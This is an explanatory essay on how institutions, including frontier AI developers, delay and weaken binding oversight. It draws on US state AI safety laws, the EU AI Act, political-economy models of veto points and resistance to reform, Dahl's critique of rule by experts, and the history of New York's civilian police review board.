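# How those in power delay and weaken binding oversight: from intelligence agencies and banks to frontier AI developers

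## What binding oversight is, and where it can be held up

Some organisations control things that many other people depend on. Examples are an intelligence agency, a small group of banks that deals in most of a country's derivatives, and a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each is a *controlling institution*, and the executives, founders, directors or agency heads who decide what it does are its *controllers*. An *overseer* is a person or body outside their command that checks what the institution does. Attempts to give overseers legal force usually meet objections, many sincere and some right, and the oversight often arrives later or weaker than its drafters intended.

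Without legal force, no official can fine an AI company for skipping tests of its models for dangerous abilities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers two *voluntary commitments*, which are public promises that no authority can enforce as law. Twenty leading AI companies signed the first, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024. The second is a White House order issued in June 2026, under which companies that choose to take part give the federal government access to their models before release.

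From 1 January 2027, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require a large developer to send a state office a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. If it fails to, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

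That arrangement gives the office the four powers that make oversight binding. The first is *information*, because without a duty to report, the office sees only what the company chooses to show. The second is *decision*, because an overseer that learns of a danger but can't order a change can only watch. The third is *sanction*, because an order is only advice if the company can ignore it without penalty. The fourth is *security from dismissal*, because an overseer whom the company can sack will weigh that risk before using the other three.

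### How far the AI laws meet the definition

The American state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. These laws are partly binding when measured against the four powers.

The power to decide is the weakest part of this oversight. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives no official the power to order a company to change or withhold a model. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore makes a company's promises binding but lets the people who control the company choose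 them. This is still stronger than a voluntary commitment, because breaking the framework now carries a financial penalty and misleading the public about compliance is itself a violation.

California's penalties are small for large companies. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company classed as large, though several violations could add up.

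Illinois goes furthest on information, and its law shows why auditors need security from dismissal. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, who may see unredacted documents. The state is entitled to a redacted copy of the report. The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the act's audit rules set no minimum term, so a company that dislikes a frank report can hire a different auditor the next year. The company cannot replace the Attorney General, who enforces the act.

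### Who the incumbents are

*Incumbents* are the controllers together with the officials, legislators and existing regulators whose authority new oversight would reduce. A legislator may want strict rules for AI companies but still oppose the body that would write them, because it would reduce the legislator's own authority.

An example arose in Congress after the November 2026 elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. These leaders may also have a fair case, since a standing committee has staff and experience that a new panel would need to build.

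Regulators can be in the same position, although their motive is harder to establish. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business conduct, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The vote concerned who has power over AI, but it doesn't show that the commissioners were guarding their own power. States make similar claims against their cities. California's act overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

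### The stages of a measure

A measure passes through seven stages before it changes what a company does: proposal, committee, floor vote, signature, start date, detailed rules and enforcement. A *veto point* is a stage at which one person or body can stop the measure, so supporters have to get past every one. *Delay* is anything that makes binding oversight take effect later than it otherwise would. *Dilution* is anything that leaves oversight in place but reduces what it covers, requires or can enforce.

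Oversight can be delayed at the proposal stage if nobody files a bill or if its sponsor withdraws it. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, though he plans to reintroduce it next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Dilution is hard to see at this stage because a sponsor can drop a demand before writing it down. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained that requirement. Their sponsors may have thought it was unwise or could not pass.

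A committee chair controls the calendar, and a bill that never gets a hearing can die without anyone voting against it. Legislators can also weaken a bill by amendment, and even a large cut can fit on one line. For example, an analysis by the California Legislature lists, among the changes to SB 53, a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A bill gets a floor vote only if leaders are willing to schedule one, and in the US Senate most bills also need 60 votes to end debate. The Democrats' 56 seats in the new Senate will leave them four short, and a bill's supporters may give up clauses to win those four votes. Floor votes can also go against those resisting oversight. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

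After a state legislature passes a bill, the governor decides whether to sign it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. New York's, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Signing on such terms can weaken a bill that both chambers have already passed. Requests for a veto sometimes fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

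The plainest form of delay is a late start date written into the law itself. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, but its audits begin on 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the gap gives developers time they need to build compliance programmes. Legislators can also move a date after a law passes, as the European Union did with parts of its AI Act.

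Many laws leave the details to an agency or a standards body. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but someone still has to decide what those standards are for AI model safety. Until then, companies can argue that they don't know what the law requires. Whoever writes the standard can also make it easy to meet. Even small choices about these details matter. For example, California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule for its quarterly risk summaries, while in New York the developer can request one but needs the office's agreement.

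Officials can delay enforcement without a vote by declining to open a case. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether few cases were brought because little went wrong or because enforcement was lax. New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and developers will pay the costs of administering the state's act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that fails to register.

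*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator (or a legislature) comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. People suspect it most often at the last two stages. A regulator that depends on companies for its facts, recruits or political support may become captured without anyone taking a bribe. Agreement with industry does not by itself prove capture, because industry is sometimes right.

A higher level of government can still override a measure that survives all seven stages, which is called *preemption*. Preemption can set a *floor*, which lets stricter local laws stand, or a *ceiling*, which overrides them too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, was introduced in July 2026 with a ceiling that would have stopped states from adding their own duties for AI developers on openness about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes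 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline in November that would instead set a floor, letting more protective state laws stand.

### The laws that bound frontier developers by December 2026

| Law | When its duties apply | Main duties for large developers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
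| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; send risk summaries to the state | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
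| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026, as enacted | Document the model; for the riskiest models, assess and reduce risks | Varies with severity | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only one of the three American laws was in operation at the start of December 2026. The laws also cover less than their headings suggest. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

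CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. The rules also come closer to providing all four powers. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission request documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act does not require third-party evaluations, and Illinois's audits come closer to that than the Act does.

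The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute on 2 December 2026, according to Keith. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills with mandatory duties had yet to become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would press for a statute, but that divided government made its scope and timing uncertain. The federal government did issue a binding order in June 2026, when it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two models made by the developer Anthropic. The order governed who could use the models and did not set up a standing overseer.

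### Telling a stall from a sincere objection

Someone who wants a better law and someone who wants no law can raise the same objection. To tell them apart, this reference uses three working tests of its own: whether the objector names what would satisfy them, helps to supply it, and accepts the measure once they have it.

Hochul's handling of the RAISE Act passes all three tests. She complained in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. The changes also diluted the act by bringing it closer to California's, so a sincere objection can still weaken a law. The tests cover only the objector's conduct and can't show whether the objection was right.

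CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that the real question was whether there would be a harmonised national approach. CCIA has therefore named a condition, but nobody can know yet whether it will help write a national standard with real duties in it and accept one that passes. Rejecting a federal floor would not prove bad faith, because a floor leaves in place the state differences that CCIA objects to.

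The third test is the most informative, because naming a condition is easy and helping to meet it can be easy too, but it also takes the longest to give a result. Some people will fail the first test honestly because they believe no such law should exist, so they have no condition to name and oppose the measure openly. Others can't help to meet their own condition because they lack the money or the access. A new condition isn't automatically a stall either. It depends on whether a new fact prompted it or only the news that somebody had met the old one.

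## Why delay pays those in control

An institution in control can gain a lot by delaying binding oversight, even when everyone expects it to come eventually. The gain depends on how much each year without oversight is worth to the institution and how long the delay is likely to last.

### The value of staying free

Suppose freedom from oversight is worth V a year to the institution. V could include money saved on audits, income from selling a product sooner, and whatever the controllers would pay to keep making their own decisions. Let h be the chance each year that oversight takes effect, and let r be the discount rate, the rate at which a payment loses present value for each year it is delayed.

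Call the total value of staying free W. At the end of the first year the institution collects V. With probability 1 − h it is also still free, so it still holds something worth W. Discounting by one year gives

W = (V + (1 − h)W) / (1 + r)

which simplifies to

W = V / (r + h).

If V is $1 billion, r is 0.10 and h is 0.40, then W is $2.00 billion and the expected wait for oversight, 1/h, is 2.5 years. If opponents cut h to 0.20, W rises to $3.33 billion and the expected wait to 5 years. The institution would gain by spending anything less than $1.33 billion to halve the yearly chance of oversight.

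The same method puts a value on other outcomes:

| Outcome | Expected wait | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent chance of oversight each year | 2.5 years | $2.00 billion |
| 20 percent chance each year | 5 years | $3.33 billion |
| No oversight for three years, then 40 percent each year | 5.5 years | $3.99 billion |
| 40 percent each year, but a weak law leaves the institution half of V for good | 2.5 years | $6.00 billion |

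With these numbers, the institution gains more from dilution than from either kind of delay, because a weak law, unlike a delay, may last indefinitely. If V grows by 20 percent a year, halving h is worth about $4.5 billion instead of $1.33 billion.

A company can gain from delaying a bill even if its executives sincerely think the bill is bad, so none of this establishes their motives. V can also be negative, for instance if customers trust audited products more or if the law would force rivals to match safety work the company already does.

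### The arithmetic of veto points

Opponents can lower h at any stage that a measure has to pass. A filed bill still has to get through six of the seven stages described earlier, from committee to enforcement. If it has an 80 percent chance of getting through each one intact, its chance of getting through all six is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. It would need an 89 percent chance at every stage to have even odds overall.

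If opponents halve the chance of success at one stage, from 80 to 40 percent, the overall chance also halves, to 13 percent. The effect is the same at any stage, so they can pick the one where influence is cheapest or the fewest people are watching. If supporters make one attempt a year, this raises the value of staying free of binding oversight from about $2.8 billion to $4.3 billion.

The 80 percent is only an illustration, and the multiplication assumes the stages are independent. A bill popular enough to win a floor vote is probably more likely to be signed, in which case its chance of becoming law would be higher than 26 percent.

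The political scientist George Tsebelis, who developed the theory of *veto players*, defines them in *Veto Players* (2002) as the people or groups who must agree before a policy can change. In the United States they include the president, the House and the Senate. Large changes become harder when there are more veto players, when their views differ more and when each is more united internally. The number of stages is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a change will be, because six stages run by people who agree with each other may be less of an obstacle than two run by opponents.

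Tsebelis does not judge whether this stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the current policy. In his example, many veto players tend to preserve high budget deficits in a country used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits in a country used to those, such as Switzerland. Likewise, once an oversight law is in force, its opponents need every veto player's agreement to repeal it, so they have a strong reason to fight it before it passes.

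### How a law can fail when most people would gain

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the best-known explanation. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a law would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 300 million people by $10 each. The public would gain three times what the companies would lose. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend a week at the legislature for $10, especially when they would get it anyway if others did the work.

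Olson's argument can also count against passing new laws. The law professor Gregory Dickinson cites it in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) to argue that big technology companies will shape whatever rules legislatures write for them, and that those rules will protect them from competitors. He would rather leave AI mostly to general law on injury, contracts and fraud. That avoids giving the industry new rules to shape, but general law often applies only after someone has been hurt. This is a serious drawback when dealing with the disasters that the state AI laws are meant to prevent.

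Even when nobody lobbies, a majority can vote down a reform that would benefit it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) proves this for voters who are rational, don't mind risk and know exactly how many people will gain. The paper's example places people along a continuous line, but the numbers are easier to follow with 100 voters.

Forty of the voters work in an industry that the reform would help. The other 60 work in an industry that it would hurt, but 20 of them would move to the industry it helps and gain too. In total, 60 people would gain 0.2 units each and 40 would lose 0.2 units each. But none of the 60 in the harmed industry knows who the 20 will be, so each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, an average loss of about 0.067. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails even though it would have made a majority of voters better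 off.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that most of them come to regret. But then they find out how they fared and can repeal it. Voters who reject a reform learn nothing new, so they will reject it again. This difference creates the bias towards leaving things as they are.

Fernandez and Rodrik see the pattern in trade reforms in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments overrode the objections of businesses that later became the reforms' firmest defenders. *What Drives Opposition to Economic Reforms?*, a study of privatisation in India, also found that uncertainty explained early opposition, even among voters who later supported the policy.

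The bias may be weaker than the original model implies. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, pointed out that a reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it, and they then vote to keep it. Similarly, once companies have paid for compliance teams and auditors have built businesses around an AI oversight law, both could have less reason to want it repealed.

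Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by spelling out whom a law covers, but specific criteria can become outdated and hard to change. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that legislators probably added that figure to reassure startups. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose underlying model had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. Updating the figure would have taken a new bill, which would have had to pass every veto point again.

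### When those in power block change, and when they don't

Those in control may care more about losing power than about losing money. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that some nineteenth-century rulers blocked industrial growth, even though it would have given them more to tax, because of the *political replacement effect*: economic change can enrich a ruler's rivals or stir up unrest, which makes the ruler easier to remove. Rulers can use their power to claim a share of the gains, but once they lose it they can't enforce promises of compensation.

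Acemoglu and Robinson's account differs from Olson's, in which groups mainly protect their income. Britain's landed aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the aristocracy did so because it kept its political power.

In their model, rulers with strong competitors accept change because they are likely to lose office if they don't. Very secure rulers also accept it, because it doesn't threaten them. Rulers in between, who are fairly secure but still fear removal, block it. In the paper, the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary belong to this middle group, and those of Britain and Germany are among the secure. On an index of industrial output per person that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Germany had reached 85 by 1913, Austria-Hungary 32 and Russia 20. These figures fit the model but don't prove it, because the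 countries differed in many other ways.

Rulers are also more likely to block change when holding power is very profitable, and less likely when they face a foreign threat. Russia's rulers, for example, began to support industrialization after losing the Crimean War.

The model is about economic development, so it applies to oversight only by analogy. If the analogy holds, those in control will accept duties that only cost them money sooner than they will accept an overseer who can overrule them. California's SB 53 fits this pattern because it gives no official the power to overrule developers, though its drafters may have left that power out for other reasons.

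The analogy is weaker for foreign threats. Military defeat pushed Russia's rulers to accept change, but foreign competition in AI gives people a reason to resist restrictions. Winter and Bullock support some oversight, but they also argue that limits on AI in democracies might not make the world safer, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

### When waiting is right

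Waiting makes sense when a decision is hard to reverse and the people making it will soon know more. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open *option value*.

A hypothetical legislature is considering a strict licensing law for AI. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a serious danger is real. If it is, passing the law now brings a net benefit of $50 billion. If not, the law wastes $10 billion before the legislature can repeal it. The expected value of passing the law now is therefore 0.2 × $50 billion − 0.8 × $10 billion = $2 billion.

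Now suppose the legislature waits two years, finds out whether the danger is real and acts only if it is. If the danger is real, the wait causes $5 billion of harm, which reduces the law's benefit to $45 billion. Waiting is worth 0.2 × $45 billion = $9 billion, much more than acting now.

But this assumes that the legislature will learn the truth and still be able to act on it. If the chance of both is s, waiting is worth $9 billion multiplied by s, which beats acting now only if s is above 22 percent. If an expiry date limits the waste from an unneeded law to $2 billion, acting now is worth $8.4 billion, and waiting is better only if s is above 93 percent.

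The general condition for waiting is

(1 − p)C > p[sD + (1 − s)B]

where p is the chance that the danger is real, C is the cost of an unneeded law, D is the harm done during the wait and B is the benefit of acting now if the danger is real. In words, waiting is right when the expected waste from an unneeded law is greater than the expected loss from waiting, including the risk of being too late.

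In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why control can come too late, a problem known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course fairly easily but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

There are good reasons to worry about acting early. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers almost immediately made mostly obsolete. Dickinson warns of *ossification*, in which rulemaking procedures become so burdensome that agencies stop updating their rules. Both problems make C larger. But Winter and Bullock also point out that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. If they start only when the danger is obvious, the best time to act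 will probably have passed.

Their solution, *radical optionality*, is to hold off on heavy regulation while spending freely on the ability to regulate well later. The approach includes reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and government testing of models. They argue that these measures would cost companies very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government roughly one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the rule, but none of the companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

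But preparation alone doesn't get a law passed. When the danger becomes clear, supporters will still face every veto point, and by then the industry may be richer and better organised. Winter and Bullock suggest, as one option, an if-then rule, which a legislature passes in advance but takes effect only if a specified event happens. Supporters could then win the main vote before the emergency, although somebody would still have to decide whether the event had occurred.

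A request for delay can be judged partly by how much the legislature would learn during the wait. If nobody gathers information in that time, the legislature may know little more at the end than it did at the start. A company that asks for time but accepts reporting duties in the meantime increases what the legislature can learn, while one that also opposes the reporting reduces it, even if its objections are sincere.

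### What a three-year wait could mean for AI

The harm from waiting also depends on how fast the technology changes. Some proposals would freeze state AI laws for three years. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave a slower figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

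At the faster rate, task length would double nine times in three years, growing 512-fold. At the slower rate, it would double just over five times, growing about 35-fold. If models could handle eight-hour tasks at the start of the freeze, by the end they could handle tasks of about two working years at the faster rate, or seven working weeks at the slower rate.

This calculation extends a trend that may not hold. Progress could slow if companies run short of computing power or money, and a model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous. But institutions have also been wrong in expecting growth to slow. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 percent a year.

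Fast progress can increase the harm done during a wait and leave less time to act afterwards. But it also produces evidence sooner and makes detailed early rules go out of date faster, as happened with SB 1047's cost threshold. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for detailed technical rules and weakest for reporting duties, which are easy to repeal and provide the information that the wait is supposed to produce.

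## The claim that new overseers lack the expertise

A common argument for delaying legislation is that the proposed overseers don't yet know enough. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument about AI on American television. According to Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech*, Schmidt believed nobody outside the industry could know the technology well enough to say where its "reasonable boundaries" should lie. He warned against "premature regulation" and said he would much prefer an agreement among the leading companies.

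Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseeing an institution requires knowledge of what it does.
2. Only people inside the institution have that knowledge.
3. So outsiders should wait until they have learned enough, or leave the decisions to insiders.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. An overseer who lacks knowledge can hire people who have it, or use legal powers to demand it. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that reported in 2021, so the government had already drawn on the expertise of at least one insider.

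### Building, checking and judging

"Knowledge" in this argument can mean the ability to build a system, to check claims about it, or to judge how much risk is acceptable. Insiders have a large advantage in building systems because few people outside the frontier developers have trained a frontier model, and the companies keep many of their methods secret.

Checking a claim about a system usually takes less knowledge than building the system. A tester who couldn't train a model can still find out whether it will give instructions for making a weapon. Insiders can also miss things that an outsider would think to ask about. *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture the political scientist Robert Dahl drew from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, gives two examples that someone could ask about without knowing how to design a warhead. As late as 1982, the command that watches for attacks on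 North America had no reliable emergency power supply for its warning centre. And the official who looked after the "Football", the locked case with the president's coded launch orders, later wrote that no president from Johnson to Carter could open it, because only aides and a few officers had the combination.

An overseer can be useful even if it is much less skilled than the institution it oversees. Suppose a company's own testers miss 10 percent of dangerous models, and the overseer misses half of those. Then only 5 percent get past both. But if the overseer only reads the company's own test results, it will probably miss nearly everything the company missed and add almost nothing. Independent access to the model is therefore at least as important as matching the company's skill.

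A less skilled overseer will also raise false alarms. Suppose a company makes 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and its testers catch 9 of those. The overseer has an even chance of catching the tenth, but wrongly holds up 9 of the 90 safe models. Engineers can help estimate these numbers, but they have no special authority on whether an even chance of stopping one dangerous model justifies delaying nine safe ones.

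### Dahl's reply to rule by experts

Dahl argued against *guardianship*, the idea, dating back to Plato's *Republic*, that a specially qualified minority should rule. He thought nuclear weapons offered about the best case for it, because few policies are as complex and none could harm as many people.

In reply, Dahl separated *instrumental knowledge* (how the world works and what a policy would do) from moral understanding. Nuclear policy needs both, because someone has to decide moral questions such as whether a country may risk a nuclear war to deter one, which targets it may aim at, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially good at such questions, and he suspected that their specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

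He also argued that experts lose their advantage when a decision combines uncertainty with a trade-off between different goods. In his example, a country must choose between two strategies for preventing nuclear war. The first is more likely to work, but nearly everyone would die if it failed. The second is less likely to work, but about a quarter of the population would die if it failed.

Suppose one strategy carries a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone in the country, and another carries a 40 percent chance of one that would kill 25 percent of the population. The expected share killed is 10 percent under both. Strategists might improve the estimates of these probabilities. But people who most want to avoid any nuclear war will prefer the first strategy, people who most want the country to survive will prefer the second, and neither group is making a technical mistake.

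Experts may not be consistent about risk. Dahl cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one that had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the researchers described the same options in different words, most people preferred the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

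The American state AI laws contain judgements of this kind. Legislators cannot determine whether 50 deaths or serious injuries is the right threshold for a catastrophe just by knowing how models are trained.

Dahl's argument still leaves a large role for experts. He distinguishes guardianship from *delegation*, in which people give experts authority but can take it back. A legislature that lets a company run its own safety tests for two years has delegated the work. Schmidt's proposed agreement among companies would not have been guardianship in Dahl's full sense either, since Congress could have legislated later.

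In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others. That may be true, but anyone using it to defend the people who control an AI company would have to show that they are the ones with those competences, and skill at training models or running a business is poor evidence of that.

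By December 2024 Schmidt's public position was closer to Dahl's. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, quotes him as saying "Government has a role". Recalling the views of the late Henry Kissinger, he added that technologists should not make these decisions alone. Someone can believe that insiders know the most about AI and still want them to share decisions about it, but in 2023 Schmidt had wanted the companies to settle the boundaries among themselves.

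### New York's civilian police review board

New Yorkers argued for four decades about whether civilians could judge the police. The Civilian Complaint Review Board's *History* dates the board to 1953, when the police department set it up as a committee of three deputy commissioners. Police officers investigated complaints from the public, and the deputy commissioners decided whether to recommend discipline.

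In April 1964, reformers on the city council proposed an all-civilian board, but Mayor Robert Wagner kept the proposal from reaching a vote (Hayes, 2020, *How the Police Benevolent Association Became a Political Force*). That July, a police officer killed James Powell, a Black fifteen-year-old, and six days of unrest followed. John Lindsay campaigned on reforming the board and was elected mayor in 1965. In May 1966, he added four civilians to the board's three police officials.

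*How a Campaign for Racial Trust Turned Sour* (Jacoby, 1992) notes that Lindsay's board dealt only with minor rule infractions and could not enforce anything. The main police union, the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, still promised to spend its entire treasury of $1.5 million to defeat it. The union and its allies collected more than 91,000 signatures, over three times what they needed to force a referendum. In November, New Yorkers voted by 63 to 36 percent to remove the civilians from the board.

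Walter Arm, a former deputy police commissioner, argued in a May 1966 magazine article that only police officers were qualified to judge other officers, according to the summary of the article, "Civilians Shouldn't Judge Cops", in The Saturday Evening Post's *How to Police the Police* (2015). The campaign touched on the same idea in a pamphlet about "amateur" review boards, but mainly warned that good officers were retiring rather than submit to them. Hayes found that the pamphlet offered no evidence for this.

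Most of the other arguments did not concern civilians' expertise. Police Commissioner Vincent Broderick called civilian review a "cruel hoax" that would lower morale, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *NYC Police Commissioner Opposes Civilian Review of the Police*. The union claimed that the mayor had no authority to create the board. WNYC's *Police Corruption and the Civilian Review Board* reproduces a statement in which the union's president, John Cassese, said he was tired of "giving in to minority groups". He also told voters that a review board would do Russia a great service. Newspaper advertisements played on fear of crime. The best known showed a young white woman alone on a dark street outside a subway entrance.

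Jacoby records a more serious worry among officers, that extra scrutiny would restrict them in dangerous situations. This worry is partly about expertise, because someone who has never faced an armed suspect may misjudge a decision that an officer had a second to make. But a board can hear evidence from experienced officers, and three of the seven members of Lindsay's board came from the police department. Cassese objected to having any civilians on the board.

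The wording of the union's proposed law is better evidence of what the union wanted than the campaign slogans are. *Cassese v. Katz* (1966) records that the proposal's stated purpose was to preserve the "independence and integrity" of the police service. It would have stopped the mayor, the police commissioner and every other city official from authorising an outside body to receive, investigate or hear civilian complaints. That would have ruled out an outside panel of retired detectives as well as one of clergymen. The measure that passed required every board member to be a full-time employee of the police department, and neither text set any requirement for expertise.

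The board's supporters were not arguing about expertise either. Lawrence Walsh, a former federal judge who studied the department for Lindsay, recommended civilian members so that the public would trust the board's impartiality. In *Cassese v. Lindsay* (1966), the New York Supreme Court quoted an association of local lawyers who saw no reason to doubt the fairness of the existing police-run board but thought the public needed more assurance.

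The claim about expertise probably did little to decide the vote. Jacoby describes a 1969 study in which Edward Rogowsky, Louis Gold and David Abbott surveyed a white middle-class neighbourhood in Brooklyn. They concluded that race was the most significant factor, although many people who opposed the board held mixed views about it and were also afraid of crime and unrest. One neighbourhood can't represent the whole city, but the finding fits the campaign's advertisements.

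The referendum kept civilians off the board for about twenty years. In 1986, the city council passed a law that let the mayor appoint half of a new twelve-member board. In August 1988, film of police clearing Tompkins Square Park showed officers kicking people on the ground. The board investigated and severely criticised the police, but it could not obtain film from local news outlets because it had no *subpoena power*, the legal power to demand evidence.

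Police held a raucous demonstration at City Hall in 1992 during the fight over an all-civilian board. City Journal's *Uncivil History Civilian Review Board* compares the demonstration with the events of 1966. In 1993 Mayor David Dinkins and the council created the all-civilian board and gave it subpoena power, but it could still only recommend discipline. Cassese had predicted in 1966 that New York would have no police department after a year of civilian review, but the department still exists decades after the all-civilian board was created.

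### How a body stays inexpert

The board had trouble getting film of the park because it lacked legal power, but to outsiders this could easily have looked like incompetence. When legislators deny a body access, staff or money, it learns little, and opponents can then cite its ignorance as a reason to keep denying it those things. Legislators can start this cycle before a body exists, as California's did when they removed a proposed expert agency from SB 1047.

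New York City at first underfunded its all-civilian police oversight board, the Civilian Complaint Review Board, which could not keep up with complaints. After the scandal over police treatment of Abner Louima in 1997, the city steadily raised the board's budget, and the board hired dozens more investigators and experienced managers to supervise them. The board says its work improved dramatically as a result. This is its own assessment, but hiring more investigators can plausibly reduce a backlog caused by having too few.

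The US Office of Technology Assessment is a less clear example. Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995) explains that Congress created it in 1972 mainly because members wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. Congressional committees requested all its projects, and it released its reports to them and to the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* counts nearly 750 assessments and other reports. By 1995 the office had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million.

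A new majority in Congress ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment that year as part of a pledge to cut legislative staff. Critics said that its reports were slow and expensive, that some were biased and that other agencies could do the same work. Kunkle found that members had worried about duplication since the office was proposed. An encyclopaedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, suggests that the office's neutrality made it harder to defend, because a body that only supplied information seemed easy to replace with Congress's existing research service.

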